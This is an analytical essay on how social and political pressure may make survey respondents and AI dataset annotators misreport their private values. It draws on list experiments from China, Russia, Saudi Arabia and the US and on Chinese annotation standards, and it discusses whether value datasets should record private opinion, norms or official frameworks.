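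This is good evidence that some of the goodwill is real. It does not show how many people share it, since the average can be positive even if a sizeable minority has negative feelings. Carter, Carter and Schick also object that such tests are not anonymous, and that a quick positive response may come from an internalized threat of repression. The second objection is difficult to test, because if a positive response to the state can count as fear, a researcher using this method could never find evidence of sincere support.

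Another way to look for fear is to compare answers before and after political danger suddenly increases. *Lying or Believing?* (Jiang and Yang, 2016) did this with a political purge in China, and Li counts it among the studies that found significant falsification. A purge gives people a reason to be more careful about what they say, while their everyday experience of government stays much the same, so a rise in expressed support immediately afterwards could reflect caution. It could also be sincere, for instance if people approve of removing an official they consider corrupt. The comparison needs some way to separate these reactions, and it measures only the change in falsification, not how much existed before the purge.

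People may also overstate their support without being afraid. Nicholson and Huang measured self-monitoring, the tendency to adjust one's behaviour to make a good impression. People high in this trait overstated their trust in the central government significantly more than others. The trait made no significant difference for local government or the term limit. Nicholson and Huang still consider fear the main cause.

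Truex relays another explanation from the economist Yasheng Huang: Chinese respondents sometimes treat a survey like an exam and try to guess the "standard" answer. Someone doing this would give the official position even if they felt perfectly safe. A list might reduce this too, because no count is the right answer. The gap between direct and list estimates therefore should not be read as the share of people who are frightened.

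Other people avoid giving an opinion. Truex and Xiaoxiao Shen estimate from rates of "don't know" and missing answers that roughly 10% of Chinese citizens are uncomfortable revealing their attitudes toward the government in surveys. Dropping these answers from an analysis can make public support look higher than it is.

### Putin's popularity in 2015

The best-known Russian list experiments initially found little sign of falsification. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues surveyed about 1,600 Russians in January 2015 and a similar number in March, as they recount in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (2023). The control group counted how many of three leaders of parliamentary parties they generally supported: Vladimir Zhirinovsky, Gennady Zyuganov and Sergei Mironov. The treatment group's list also included Putin.

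In January the control group supported 1.11 politicians on average and the treatment group 1.92, which implies that 81% supported Putin. The direct question gave 86%. A second list, which placed Putin alongside the former leaders Stalin, Brezhnev and Yeltsin, gave 79%. In March the two lists gave 80% and 79%, compared with 88% from the direct question. The four list estimates were 5 to 9 points below the direct answers, and Frye and colleagues concluded that most of Putin's support was sincere.

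### Support for the war among Toloka workers

*Solid support or secret dissent?* (Chapkovski and Schaub, 2022) used a list experiment to estimate Russians' support for the war in Ukraine. In an online sample of 3,000 Russians, 71% supported the war when asked directly, compared with 61% in the list experiment. An earlier survey, which Chapkovski and Schaub carried out on 4 April 2022 and described on a London School of Economics blog, found a larger drop, from 68% to 53%.

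The April survey's 3,000 respondents came from Toloka, a platform where workers complete small paid tasks, including labelling data for AI systems. Toloka workers are younger, more urban and better educated than Russians overall, so the sample doesn't represent the country. It is unusually relevant to annotation, though, because dataset makers hire from this workforce and the respondents answered a political question on the platform where they earn money.

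The control list contained monthly payments to poor families, the legalization of same-sex marriage, and state measures to prevent abortion. The treatment list added "the actions of the Russian armed forces in Ukraine". A reader of the blog pointed out that this wording may have raised support in both versions of the question, because some people will have thought of supporting the soldiers rather than the decision to invade.

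Chapkovski and Schaub divided the April respondents by their willingness to take risks. Among the more cautious half, support was 66% when asked directly and 46% in the list. Among the other half, the method made little difference. This fits the idea that people hid their opposition because they feared the consequences. In a further survey, 87% of those who got most of their news from television supported the war when asked directly, but in the list their support was close to that of other respondents. Chapkovski and Schaub take this as evidence that conformity also played a part.

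Weighting the April sample by gender, age and education raised support to 71% in the direct question and 61% in the list experiment, mainly because older and less educated people were more supportive. This narrowed the gap from 15 points to 10. Chapkovski and Schaub were not confident that the weights made the sample representative, since online workers differ from other Russians in other ways.

### Artificial deflation and placebo lists

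Artificial deflation, the fall in an estimate that a longer list can cause by itself, occurs if people count fewer items than they would accept one at a time. Suppose that putting an item in a list reduces the chance that a respondent counts it by d. With J harmless items, the control group's average is too low by J × d, and the treatment group's is too low by (J + 1) × d. The difference between the groups is therefore too low by

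(J + 1)d − Jd = d

If d is 0.09, the list will underestimate support by nine points.

The 2015 Russian surveys showed signs of this. In March, the control group supported an average of 1.32 of three foreign leaders (Alexander Lukashenko, Angela Merkel and Nelson Mandela) when asked about each separately, but only 1.14 when asked how many on a list they supported. The difference is about 0.06 per leader, which would lower a list estimate by six percentage points.

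Frye and colleagues used a placebo list to measure how the method itself affects an estimate. They added Fidel Castro to the list of foreign leaders, assuming Russians would feel free to say what they thought of him. The list estimate of Castro's support was nine points below the 60% who expressed it directly, although chance could have produced a gap that size. Putin's gap in the same survey was eight or nine points, so it could not be taken as evidence of hidden opposition.

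When Frye and colleagues repeated the experiments in 2020–21, Putin's gaps had grown to between 9 and 24 points, and the placebo gaps had grown as well. Fear may have risen over that period, because the Russian security services had poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and the authorities had arrested him and detained many protesters. But the growth in the placebo gaps makes fear a less certain explanation for the growth in Putin's. The next table compares the two sets of gaps, using 2015 and 2021 figures from a memo Frye and colleagues wrote for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region, and 2022 figures from their article.

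| Survey | Putin: direct minus list | Placebo: direct minus list | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | 8 to 9 points | Castro, 9 | −1 to 0 |
| March 2021 | 19 to 24 | Castro, 22 | −3 to 2 |
| June 2021 | 21 to 23 | Brezhnev, 22 | −1 to 1 |
| June 2021 | 21 to 23 | Pavel Grudinin, 12 | 9 to 11 |
| June 2022, lists of people | 21 | Castro, 14 | 7 |
| June 2022, lists of statements | 29 | Castro, 31 | −2 |

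In June 2021, 69% of respondents said directly that they supported Putin, while list experiments, which hide individual answers, put his support at 46% and 48%. Placebo lists about other politicians also gave lower support than direct questions did, by 22 points for Brezhnev and 12 points for Grudinin, a Communist Party presidential candidate. Without these placebos, a researcher might have concluded that Putin had lost his majority. Adding 22 points to his list estimates gives 68–70%, and adding 12 gives 58–60%.

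The subtraction does not prove that everyone was honest, because each gap has a margin of error of about 10 points and the difference between two gaps has a margin of roughly 14. Even where that difference is close to zero, more than 10% of Russians could have been hiding their opposition to Putin.

Frye and colleagues consider whether the placebo gaps could also reflect preference falsification. If so, Russians would have to be overstating their support for Castro, Brezhnev and Grudinin about as much as for Putin. Navalny's support was 20–22% in direct questions and 15–23% in lists, so Russians would also have to feel free to discuss him shortly after his arrest. Frye and colleagues find this implausible and think it more likely that Putin was roughly as popular as the polls suggested. If deflation affected Navalny's lists as well, his real support was higher than either method showed, and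 people were hiding it.

It is unclear how to correct for deflation. In 2021, the list estimates were between 60% and 64% of the direct ones for the placebo figures, and between 63% and 70% for Putin. This would be consistent with lists missing a similar proportion of each figure's supporters. But in the statement lists of 2022, Castro's support was 54% when measured directly and 23% when measured by list. If the lists missed the same proportion of Putin's supporters, his list estimate of 55% would imply true support of about 129%. Frye and colleagues accept that deflation may vary between politicians in some unknown way. If it does, these lists could not establish how popular any of them was.

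Frye and colleagues also do not know why deflation increased after 2015. Interviewers had switched from paper to tablets, and the Levada Center, the polling organization, had taken over the random assignment, but neither change is an obvious cause. They recommend that researchers use placebo lists as standard practice and attribute a gap to falsification only when there is evidence that deflation is small.

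### How much of the Chinese gap could survive?

The Chinese studies do not provide that evidence. Carter, Carter and Schick checked for inattention, floor and ceiling effects, and changes in how people answered the harmless items, but reported no placebo list, and neither did Nicholson and Huang. All four of Robinson and Tannenberg's lists concerned support for the government. The standard statistical test for a faulty list is no substitute, because a list with a moderate undercount can pass it when support is high.

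The next table shows how the result for Xi would change if the Chinese lists had the same deflation as various Russian ones. It starts from direct support of 95% and a list estimate of 68%, and assumes that, apart from the undercount, everyone answered the list honestly.

| Assumed deflation | Russian placebo | Corrected support for Xi | Share hiding opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | none | 68% | 27% |
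| 9 | Castro, 2015 | 77% | 18% |
| 14 | Castro, 2022, list of people | 82% | 13% |
| 22 | Castro and Brezhnev, 2021 | 90% | 5% |
| 31 | Castro, 2022, list of statements | 99% | none |

The last row uses the Russian format most similar to the Chinese one, with three statements as the harmless items, and it more than eliminates the gap. The gap for the system of government is larger, about 36 points, so about 5 points would remain after the same adjustment. In Nicholson and Huang's survey, a deflation of 14 points would eliminate the gap in trust in the central government.

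These are illustrations, not corrected estimates of Chinese opinion. Frye and colleagues' interviewers met people in person, while most of the recent Chinese surveys were online. Online lists can err in the other direction. Frye and colleagues cite a 2022 study of Putin's popularity, by Buckley and others, that found artificial inflation in online samples. If that happened in China, the true gap would be larger than reported.

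Some of the Chinese results are hard to explain by deflation alone. Nicholson and Huang used the same control list for both levels of government, but the gap between direct and list estimates was 13.7 points for central government and 5.3 for local government. If deflation lowered both list estimates equally, and people did not understate their trust in local government when asked directly, it could account for at most 5.3 points of either gap. That would leave more than 8 points of overstated trust in the central government, although the wide margins of error make this a weak test.

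The 2020 surveys also found a difference between ethnic groups. In June, Han respondents were about 5 points less likely than members of ethnic minorities to say directly that they supported Xi, but the list put Han support about 20 points above minority support. If the list undercounted support equally in both groups, that would not reverse their order. However, the list estimate for minorities is imprecise because the group contained only about 240 people. An undercount also can't explain the result on fear of protest, since the list gave a higher estimate than the direct question. Careless answers and the difference in wording could explain part of that increase.

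The Toloka survey provides similar evidence. Only its cautious respondents had a large gap, whereas deflation should have affected cautious and adventurous respondents alike unless one group counted less carefully. Comparisons like this cannot replace a placebo list, but together they make it likely that at least some respondents were hiding something.

Carter, Carter and Schick also say that falsification is nearly three times as common in China as in Russia. That comparison uses a 2015 Russian gap of about 7 points. Most of the Russian gaps from 2021, which is closer to the dates of the Chinese surveys, were between 19 and 24 points. Without placebo lists in both countries, the data give little reason to think that the Chinese conceal their opinions much more than Russians do.

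### Are list estimates an upper bound?

Carter, Carter and Schick argue that their estimates are an upper bound on support for the Party. People who suspect that the government monitors online surveys may not trust a list to protect them, and may count the statement about Xi without agreeing with it. As evidence, the researchers point out that support fell further for statements that implicated the leadership less directly, from 65–70% for Xi to just over 50% for the political system. People may have remained guarded about Xi even in the list.

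But respondents may like Xi better than the system. The statement about the system is also stronger, since agreeing with it means thinking the system is better than any alternative they can imagine. Someone could support Xi and be satisfied with the government while admiring some feature of another country's system. The direct answers followed the same order, although the differences were smaller.

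Concern about surveillance is still reasonable. The 2020 surveys did not record names, but they collected internet addresses, which the researchers used to identify each respondent's county. Carter, Carter and Schick consulted eight experts on Chinese surveys, none of whom had heard of reprisals against respondents, and Truex has not heard of any either. But respondents may not know this, and their answers depend on how much danger they perceive.

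Critics of the Toloka survey similarly argued that a cautious opponent of the war might count every item so that nobody could suspect them of leaving out the army. Chapkovski and Schaub replied that only 3% of the treatment group had counted every item, but they accepted that some people might still have concealed their views and that the list could overestimate support.

Fear and deflation therefore push the estimate in opposite directions. Let s be true support, d the deflation, and r the share of people who count the official statement insincerely even in a list. The list estimate is then

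L = s − d + r

The list estimate is an upper bound on true support only if r, the share of people who still answer the list insincerely, is at least as large as d, the deflation. Suppose 75% of people sincerely support a leader, deflation is 15 points and 8% of people still answer the list insincerely. The estimate will be 68%, seven points below true support, even though fear led some respondents to claim support they didn't feel.

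A placebo list can measure d but not r. People have no reason to lie about Castro, so their answers can show how the list format affects counting, but not whether they trust the format enough to give their real opinion of Xi. To settle the dispute, researchers would need a sensitive question with a known answer, like the Mississippi referendum, and an authoritarian government is unlikely to provide an official count they can trust. Until then, describing the Chinese results as an upper bound requires an assumption about which error is larger.

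### Sincere and overstated support

Most of the studies are compatible with many people sincerely supporting the government while others only say they do. In the Chinese surveys, the list estimates still show majority support for Xi and the central government. Slightly more than half of the Toloka respondents supported the war even when they could hide their answer. Truex likewise judges that support in China is broad but almost certainly inflated. Blair and colleagues found that people in authoritarian countries overstate their support by 14 points on average, which is consistent with this.

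The balance of support depends on the question. Trust in Chinese county officials was low whether or not answers were hidden, and the evidence did not show that a majority supported removing the term limit. Truex also describes a study by Jee and Zhang that used a sensitive question technique and found that about 42% of Chinese respondents opposed the current authoritarian system. About half of those opponents also rejected multi-party democracy. A label that records only whether someone accepts the official position would not capture this disagreement among opponents.

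These studies measure support for leaders, governments, political systems and a war. They do not cover everyday moral rules, such as those against selling drugs or for helping the poor, which make up much of a corpus like C-VARC. They are most relevant to rules such as "Supporting communism is good", but even there the gap in support for Xi cannot be used to estimate how many annotators would hide their disagreement.

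## Which values and which annotators are most exposed to pressure?

People who overstate their support for a president may still be honest about surrogacy or the care of elderly parents. To predict which questions people will answer insincerely, Blair and colleagues propose what they call a social reference theory. It holds that fear of judgement or punishment biases a person's answer only if four conditions hold together:

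- The person has an audience in mind, such as an interviewer, a spouse, an employer or the state.
- The person thinks this audience can find out the answer, at least approximately.
- The person thinks the audience prefers a particular answer.
- The person expects a cost for giving a different one.

The consequence can be embarrassment, a fine, prison or violence. Pressure depends on what people believe, so someone who wrongly thinks that the police read survey forms is under as much pressure as someone who is right. People can also be their own audience, for example if they don't want to admit to themselves that they neglected a duty. Respondents to the Afrobarometer, a series of surveys in African countries, differed widely in who they thought had sponsored the survey. Two annotators labelling the same rule could similarly have different audiences in mind and feel different pressures.

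### Bias by topic

Blair and colleagues collected 487 list experiments. For 264 of these, they could compare the list estimate with a direct question and had a prediction about which way people would misreport. The table shows the average difference in percentage points. A positive figure means that the share of people who claimed the opinion or behaviour when asked directly was higher than the list estimate.

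| Topic | Studies | Predicted error | Direct minus list | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian regimes | 21 | Overstated | +14 | 7 to 21 |
| Criticism of authoritarian regimes | 13 | Understated | −8 | −16 to 0 |
| Selling one's vote | 19 | Understated | −8 | −13 to −4 |
| Voting in an election | 10 | Overstated | +7 | −1 to 14 |
| Racial prejudice | 9 | Understated | +4 | −2 to 9 |
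| Religious prejudice | 12 | Understated | −1 | −7 to 4 |
| Prejudice against gay people | 16 | Understated | −1 | −8 to 6 |
| Favourable views of gay people | 5 | Overstated | −2 | −19 to 14 |

These figures come from the paper's summary table. *Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* corrects ten numbers and one sentence in the paper's text, including an estimate about prejudice against gay people that had the wrong sign. The summary table was right in every case. One correction raises the bias at which a list experiment with 1,000 people becomes more accurate than a direct question, from 5.5 to 5.6 points.

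The largest average bias, 14 points, concerns support for authoritarian regimes, where all four conditions plausibly hold. Blair and colleagues estimate that half of the true biases on this topic lie between 5 and 24 points, and that 95% lie between −14 and 42, so a researcher can't use the average to correct any one survey.

The low figures for prejudice surprised the researchers. The figures don't prove that everyone answered honestly, because list experiments are so imprecise that the results mostly rule out only average biases of 10 to 15 points or more.

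Artificial deflation of d points would raise every figure in the table by d. This makes overstated support look larger and understated criticism look smaller, so the two rows on authoritarian regimes provide a rough check. Suppose that people overstate support and understate criticism by the same amount, b. Then

b + d = 14 and −b + d = −8

which gives b = 11 and d = 3. On these assumptions, deflation accounts for only a small part of the 14 points. The estimate is crude, because the two sets of studies asked different questions and both averages have wide intervals. It also doesn't rule out the much larger deflation that researchers found in some Russian surveys.

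### When groups feel opposite pressures

An average near zero can also hide opposite pressures on different groups. *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups* (Hatz and Randahl, 2024) gives the example of Donald Trump's claims of fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. Democrats may be reluctant to admit believing the claims, while Republicans may be reluctant to admit doubting them.

In simulations, opposite biases pushed the estimate of overall bias towards zero and could make a sound list experiment fail a standard check. It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Earlier studies found apparent differences between groups, but these were too small to show with statistical confidence that the biases ran in opposite directions.

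Opposite pressures can also create a false impression of cultural disagreement. Suppose half the people in a city and half in the surrounding villages privately approve of mothers working full time. Social pressure raises the share who say they approve to 70% in the city and lowers it to 30% in the villages. If the two populations are the same size, overall stated approval is still 50%, although a fifth of the people in each are hiding their opinion.

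Two annotators from the same population would then agree on 58% of such items (0.7² + 0.3²), and two from different populations on 42% (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Without pressure, both figures would be 50%. A dataset maker might conclude that the city and the villages have different values, even though their private values are the same.

### Women's work in Saudi Arabia

A norm can survive without majority support or state enforcement if people misjudge what others think. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) asked married Saudi men aged 18 to 35 whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. In their national survey in early 2018, only 4% of such men had a wife who worked outside the home.

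The main experiment involved 500 men, invited to a hotel in Riyadh in groups of about 30. Each group came from one area, and on average a man knew 15 of the others. The men answered on their own phones, with every other chair turned round so that nobody could see a neighbour's screen. Eighty-seven percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men then guessed how many others in their group had agreed, with a $20 gift card for the closest guess. About three-quarters guessed too low.

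Social scientists call this pluralistic ignorance: most people privately hold an opinion but wrongly believe that most others reject it.

The men might have expressed support only because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues included a list experiment in their national online survey of about 1,500 men. Support was 82% when they asked directly and 80% in the list experiment, so they found no sign that men were overstating their support. In the same survey, 92% of the men underestimated how many other men were supportive.

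The list experiment could have missed a small bias, but a bias large enough to turn minority support into 82% is unlikely. With Blair and colleagues' typical values, a list experiment on 1,500 people has a margin of error of about nine points. Some men may also have feared their neighbours' disapproval while others wanted to please the researchers, and these errors would partly cancel out.

The mistaken beliefs affected what men did. The researchers showed a random half of the Riyadh participants how many men in their group had agreed. All participants then chose between a $5 gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. Among the men who had seen the result, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the others. Three to five months later, about 16% of the informed men reported that their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the others. The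 study was too small to show whether more of the informed men's wives had found jobs.

Annotators from this population could agree closely, but wrongly, that most local men oppose women working outside the home. Their labels would accurately record what men expect of one another but misrepresent what those men themselves think. Asking the annotators anonymously for their own opinions would give a more accurate picture, at least on this subject.

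The wording of an item also matters. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* surveyed male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh and found that they, too, underestimated support for women working. The pattern was markedly different for questions about how women's work affects the family, so a dataset maker can't assume that people misjudge every norm about women and work in the same way.

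### Overreported voting in the United States

People in democracies also give socially expected answers, which official counts sometimes show to be false. In the first US National Election Study, in 1952, 74% of respondents said they had voted, while official turnout was 63%. Respondents who wrongly said they had voted probably worried about embarrassment in front of the interviewer or a relative who could hear them, or disliked admitting that they had failed in a civic duty. Fear of the government is an unlikely reason, since whether someone voted is a public record in many places.

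Social pressure probably doesn't explain the whole 11-point gap. Non-voters may be less willing to take part in surveys, and some people confuse one election with another. Blair and colleagues attribute little, if any, of the error in reported turnout to pressure.

The Mississippi referendum is a clearer case, because far fewer people told an interviewer they had voted "no" than had done so. People can evidently hide an opinion on a moral question even when the state would not punish them for it.

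### Sorting the items in a value dataset

Who can see an annotator's label depends mainly on how the work is organized and is usually the same for every item in a project, but the preferred answer and the consequences of giving a different one vary by item.

The possible bias also depends on how many people privately disagree, because only they can change their answers under pressure to agree. If 98% of people sincerely believe that adults should care for their elderly parents, the bias can't exceed 2 points even if every dissenter lies. If 60% sincerely prefer the present political system, the bias can reach 40 points.

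The next table applies this reasoning to four kinds of item in a country where the state promotes an official position.

| Kind of item | Invented example | Likely audience | Preferred answer | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty and care for the old | "It is wrong to cheat a customer" | Almost anyone | Clear, and most people sincerely give it | Low |
| Family and gender norms | "Mothers of small children should stay at home" | Relatives, neighbours, colleagues | Differs between groups | Medium |
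| Patriotism | "Citizens should defend their country's reputation abroad" | Colleagues, employer, state | Clear | Medium to high |
| Political system | "One-party government suits our country best" | Employer, state | Clear, and dissent may be dangerous | High |

These ratings are inferences from the theory. Blair and colleagues had enough studies to measure the bias on political support, but they give no separate figures for honesty, family duties or patriotism.

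Social pressure poses little risk to judgments about honesty, partly because annotators judge a rule and don't have to confess anything. Someone who cheats customers may sincerely call cheating wrong, but would probably lie if asked about their own behaviour. The risk rises when a rule makes a specific demand that divides people. Nearly everyone may agree that elderly parents deserve care, while many privately reject the rule that adult children should live with them.

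The Saudi study shows why family and gender norms are harder to classify. The people whose opinion matters to an annotator are often local, and neighbours may prefer the opposite answer to the one the researchers prefer. High agreement within one group and low agreement between groups could come from different values or from different pressures.

How exposed a rule about patriotism is to pressure depends largely on its wording. Many people sincerely love their country, so a rule that people should love their country has few dissenters to pressure. A rule against criticizing the government in front of foreigners is more exposed, because more people are likely to disagree with it and the state may treat their disagreement as disloyalty.

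Official documents can help dataset makers identify high-risk items. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a safety standard for generative AI services from China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), lists 31 risks in training data and generated content. Eight are classed as violations of the core socialist values, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image, and undermining national unity and social stability. Gender discrimination appears in a separate group. The list does not include neglect of elderly parents or everyday dishonesty between individuals.

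The list shows on which subjects a trained annotator would know that some answers are unacceptable, though not what annotators privately think or fear. Developers can't avoid these subjects by making a model refuse every political question, because the standard also calls for a bank of at least 500 test questions that a model should answer, on subjects including China's political system, beliefs and history.

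### How annotation work creates pressure

Ordinary quality control can meet all four of Blair and colleagues' conditions in any country. Annotators usually know that someone will review their work, and the platform can link each label to an account. Guidelines and worked examples show which answers the employer prefers. Annotators who often disagree with their colleagues may face corrections, lose pay or get no further tasks.

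Surveys on sensitive subjects often try to remove these conditions. In the Riyadh experiment, the local survey staff had the participants' names but never saw their answers. The researchers received the answers with only the last three digits of each phone number. An annotation company usually has both names and individual labels, because it needs the names for payment and the labels for quality control.

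This pressure is reasonable when the task is to apply a guideline. It becomes a problem when a project uses the same people, accounts and reviewers to collect personal opinions, because annotators who have spent weeks being corrected for departing from a guideline may read "What do you think?" as another test.

The annotators most exposed to pressure are probably those who depend on the income, whose employer knows who they are, and who live under the authority whose position they are judging. Cautious people may also conceal more, as they seem to have done in the Toloka survey about the war in Ukraine.

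Recruiting online may add to the problem if it brings in more of the young, urban people who censored themselves most in Robinson and Tannenberg's survey in China. Annotators who have moved abroad may feel freer, but they may worry about relatives at home, and their opinions may differ from those of people who stayed.

### Chinese rules on annotation work

China's interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to write clear annotation rules, train annotators and check samples of their work. A national standard that took effect in November 2025, SAMR's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), describes in detail how companies should do this. Its provisions correspond closely to Blair and colleagues' conditions:

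| Condition | What the standard asks for |
|---|---|
| An audience | Reviewers check the labels, arbitrators settle disagreements, and supervisors inspect samples of everyone's work |
| The audience can find out the answer | Logs record who did what and when, and each correction record identifies the original annotator |
| The audience prefers one answer | Annotators receive training and take an exam on the law, the annotation rules and recognizing safety risks |
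| A different answer has a cost | Annotators who fail a later exam have their permission to annotate suspended or withdrawn |

The standard covers annotation for training generative AI. It distinguishes functional data, which teach a model to perform tasks, from safety data, which teach it to give safe responses. If more than 5% of the safety data fail the safety check, the whole batch is void. Suppose ten annotators split a batch of 1,000 safety items equally. If 51 of one annotator's answers fail the check, the work of all ten is void. The standard does not specify whether anyone loses pay, but annotators would have a reason to want their colleagues to follow the rules.

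Annotators produce preference data by scoring or ranking alternative responses to the same prompt, but the rules leave little room for personal opinion on sensitive subjects. In safety data, the response marked as better must not contain any of the listed risks. Annotators can't choose an answer that counts as harming the national image, even if they privately prefer it. High agreement on such comparisons shows that the annotators recognized the forbidden response, although the result is called preference data.

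Under the standard, an arbitrator makes the final decision when annotators disagree. The label is then submitted, discarded or sent back for relabelling. If someone later corrects it, the record must include the original and new labels, the time of each, and information about the two people responsible. The standard does not provide for anonymous labelling or for keeping a minority opinion in the finished dataset. A dissenting label may therefore be kept only as a recorded error linked to the person who made it.

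The standard's stated aims are to prevent data theft, leaks, deliberate corruption of the data and unsafe model responses. Logs and independent reviewers serve those aims, so their use does not mean that the standard was designed to police annotators' opinions. The safety data examples in its appendix concern pirated software and perpetual motion machines. Safety data may also be a small part of the work. SAMR recommends a minimum share of 3%, whereas the draft, SAMR's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), recommended 30% of annotated fine-tuning data.

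It is also uncertain how closely companies follow these rules. The "T" in the standard's number, GB/T 45674-2025, marks it as recommended, not mandatory. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre that translated SAMR's companion standard on AI services, says it is unclear how enforceable that document's stricter measures are. The annotation standard can't explain the original C-VARC labels, because Wu and colleagues posted their paper in June 2025, five months before the standard took effect.

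None of the list experiments in China, Russia or Saudi Arabia directly measured preference falsification among annotators at work. Even the Toloka workers were answering a survey, and no reviewer could reject their opinion of the war. Annotators might hide their views more often than survey respondents because an employer can identify and correct them, or less often if labelling one rule among thousands feels less like making a political statement. Survey results can therefore help dataset makers decide which items to worry about, but they can't show how many labels on those items are insincere.

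## Should a value dataset record private opinion at all?

An insincere label is an error only if the dataset is meant to record the annotator's own opinion, and people disagree about whether it should be. Some hold that a dataset should record only values people privately endorse. Others would record shared norms, or a legal or official framework. Still others doubt that most people have a settled private opinion to record.

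### The case for private endorsement

A developer who says that a dataset represents a people's values is making a claim about what those people think. If 95% of annotators accept a rule publicly but only 30% accept it privately, the claim is false for most of the people it describes, and the pressure that shaped their labels would also discourage them from objecting. Developers often consult annotators because they believe that people who live with a system should have a say in how it behaves, but when annotators label out of fear, the people they fear get that say instead.

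Opponents reply that private opinion is a poor guide to how a system should behave. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the idea that AI systems should satisfy people's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a survey in which most users say they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories. The answers may be honest, but they leave out what users would think is right after considering the copyright holders' claims. They also warn that if most annotators are insensitive to antisemitic tropes, for example, a system trained on their labels will almost certainly cause harm.

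Asking annotators for a moral judgement instead of a personal wish would deal with the first example. The second is harder, because a majority can sincerely hold a prejudice. That is a reason not to obey the majority, but a dataset can still describe its opinion accurately. Developers who claim to represent a people therefore need to know what its members privately endorse, although this knowledge alone isn't enough to decide what a model should do.

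### Shared norms

People are expected to follow norms whether or not they like them. Someone who asks an AI assistant how to behave at a funeral abroad needs to know what the mourners will expect, even if many of them privately dislike the custom. Annotators who know the custom can report it accurately whatever they feel about it, so their agreement is good evidence of the norm.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues defend norms more broadly. They propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. A system would then learn a limited set of constraints instead of a vast number of preferences. People who rank outcomes differently may also find it easier to agree on rules than on a single scale of value.

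This proposal does not support every prevailing norm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that many norms are oppressive and shape people's preferences against their own interests, so they discuss what would make an agreement fair. On one view, everyone must benefit relative to a starting position that was itself fair. On a more demanding view, which they lean towards, developers must be able to justify a standard to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. If people uphold a norm because dissent is dangerous, the fact that everyone can recite it does not show that it meets these conditions. Finding out whether people accept the norm freely would require learning what they say without the pressure, so private opinion matters again as a test of the norm.

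Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow developers to use standards that people would hypothetically agree to, which avoids much negotiation. Developers would still need to know people's interests and objections to predict what they would accept, and labels given under pressure omit the objections.

People can also be wrong about a norm, as most men in the Riyadh experiment were about women working outside the home. A model that told such men what they already expected of one another could perpetuate their mistake. Agreement on a norm is therefore weak evidence that the norm would last if people knew one another's opinions.

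### Official frameworks

A developer may have a legal duty to follow a framework, or may only need a model that knows it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example that self-driving cars should follow the rules of the road. Testing whether a car does so would not require asking annotators whether they privately like the speed limit.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model is trained on people's judgements of its responses. Developers usually describe these judgements as preferences, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that annotators typically assess how well a response meets a criterion such as helpfulness or harmlessness. They call this a "goodness-of-a-kind" judgement. The forty C-VARC annotators were making judgements of this type, so their agreement is evidence only of how consistently they applied the framework.

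This position is the easiest to defend because it is so limited, but when the official terms are vague, it can be hard to establish even that annotators applied them correctly. In September 2023 China's parliament invited comments on a draft law that would punish speech or clothing that harmed "national sentiments". *Political Persuasion in the Information Age* (Fisman, Li and Miao, 2025) reports that legal professionals warned that the police could interpret such phrases subjectively. About 100,000 people sent comments within 30 days, while the median consultation attracts 322. Annotators labelling posts under this provision would be predicting how officials would read it. Their agreement might show a shared sense of what the authorities dislike rather than correct application of a clear text.

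Applying the framework correctly does not give it authority either. A company can justify following a law by citing its legal duty, but two annotators can agree that something breaches the law without endorsing the law. If the company cites their agreement as a sign that the public accepts these values, it needs evidence that the public endorses them.

### People without a settled opinion

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost unrelated answers when researchers asked them the same political question at different times. They seemed to answer without having a stable opinion. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that the same often happens in RLHF, where some annotators have no preference and others construct one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. If so, the private opinion that a dataset maker tries to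 uncover may not exist.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether people rate very similar items consistently, using two datasets. PRISM contains ratings of chatbot responses, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful a prompt is. Two ratings by the same person counted as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, as did 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms. One PRISM annotator gave ratings of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which a user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help. A PluriHarms annotator gave 100 to one request for instructions on sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to another that differed only in wording.

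The results are weaker evidence about moral opinions than these figures suggest. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 inconsistent cases in PRISM where the annotator had seen the same text both times. They classed 25 as having no preference behind them, mostly because the content, like the greeting, gave people nothing to have a stable view about, and another 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. For example, an annotator gave 87 and later 54 to a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because the answer seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

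The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the prompts differed in meaning, so a careful annotator could have rated them differently. On the three pairs with the same meaning, 29.2% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points, and the rest were reasonably stable. One rating is therefore often a poor record of what someone thinks, but many people seem to have a view that a better measurement could find. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this, placing responses on a spectrum from no preference to a genuine one, and they do not want developers to abandon human feedback.

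Inconsistent ratings can change a dataset's conclusions. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency is not random noise that averages out. Part of the 13.2-point gap may come from the scale itself, since someone who rates nearly every prompt at 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

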